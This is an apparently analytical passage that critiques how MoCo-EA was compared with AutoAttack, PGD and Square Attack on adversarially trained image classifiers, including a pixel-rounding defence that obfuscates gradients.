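AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 defended networks, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

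MoCo-EA fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 40.5% of the 8,703 CIFAR-10 images that the network normally classified correctly. AutoAttack fooled it on 40.3%, or about 17 fewer images, and PGD on 39.6%.

AutoAttack probably ran below its full strength in this comparison. Croce and Hein tested what appears to be the same network, with the same budget of 8/255 and the same normal accuracy of 87.03%. AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to 49.25%, fooling 43.4% of the correctly classified images, about 250 more images than MoCo-EA did. AutoAttack's cross-entropy part alone fooled 40.6%, close to the figure Kim and colleagues report for all four parts combined.

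Another baseline in the comparison with MoCo-EA also did worse than expected. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) introduced a faster attack that reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all of the nearly 50 defended networks tested, by 0.1 percentage points on average. In this comparison, it succeeded on only 39.1% of images, fewer than either AutoAttack or PGD.

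MoCo-EA had a larger lead on 100 ImageNet images, fooling the classifier on 47% of them, compared with 38% for AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure may also be low, because Croce and Hein, with the same budget of 4/255, fooled a similar adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 56% of the images it had classified correctly.

A fair comparison with PGD also requires giving both attacks the same amount of computation. On CIFAR-10, MoCo-EA gained 0.9 percentage points over PGD, but each of its generations takes as much computation as seven PGD runs, and images that resist the attack can take many generations. AutoAttack also requires a lot of computation, using up to about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random-search queries on a resistant image.

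Each successful attack shows that one image's misclassification region contains at least one perturbation, but none of these success rates measures whether such regions are connected.

### The rounding test

MoCo-EA had its biggest advantage in a test with obfuscated gradients. A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker, without necessarily removing adversarial perturbations. Kim and colleagues did this by rounding every pixel value to the nearest fifth before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

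| Attack | CIFAR-10, 7,510 images | ImageNet, 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5% | 17% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 17% |
| MoCo-EA | 53.8% | 32% |

With a zero gradient, PGD never moves from its random starting point, so its 13.5% success rate is roughly that of one random perturbation. Rounding can make such a perturbation more damaging, because a change of at most 8/255, or 0.031, can push a pixel value across a rounding threshold and change the network's input by 0.2. If brightness values are evenly spread, a random perturbation does this to about 8% of them.

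AutoAttack's score of 0.0% is hard to explain, because the ensemble includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The score means that Square Attack failed on all 7,510 images, even with up to 5,000 attempts at each. Yet PGD's random starting points fooled the network on about 1,000 of them.

Square Attack has worked well against k-winners-take-all, another defence that disrupts gradients. This defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so tiny changes to the image cause jumps in the network's predictions. Croce and Hein found that Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence from 79.3% to 20.4%, while the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack reduced it only to 32.3%.

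The zero therefore suggests a fault in how AutoAttack ran, not a weakness of gradient-free attacks. On ImageNet, AutoAttack only matched PGD, so Square Attack seems to have contributed nothing there either. We cannot tell whether MoCo-EA is better than existing gradient-free methods until someone repeats the test with Square Attack working properly.

Rounding should also disable the curve fitting in MoCo-EA, because with a zero gradient the control point never leaves its starting position and the curve remains the straight path. The 53.8% would then come from blending candidates, making random changes and keeping the best results over many generations.

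Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the population-based search. But the plain evolutionary attack also uses a population, and they did not include it in this test. It succeeded on 93.3% of the CIFAR-10 images in the ℓ∞ test without defences, so it might do well here.

Tramèr and colleagues note that when a defence cleans up an image with a non-differentiable step, attackers can often ignore that step while computing the gradient. PGD with this approximation would be a stronger baseline, and would show how much of MoCo-EA's advantage comes from standard PGD having no gradient to follow.

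Attacks can differ greatly in how many errors they find even when the misclassification regions are the same. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that the cross-entropy gradient was almost entirely zero, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided all the scores by a constant, the gradient returned and PGD found many more errors. The division changed no labels, so the misclassification regions stayed the same.
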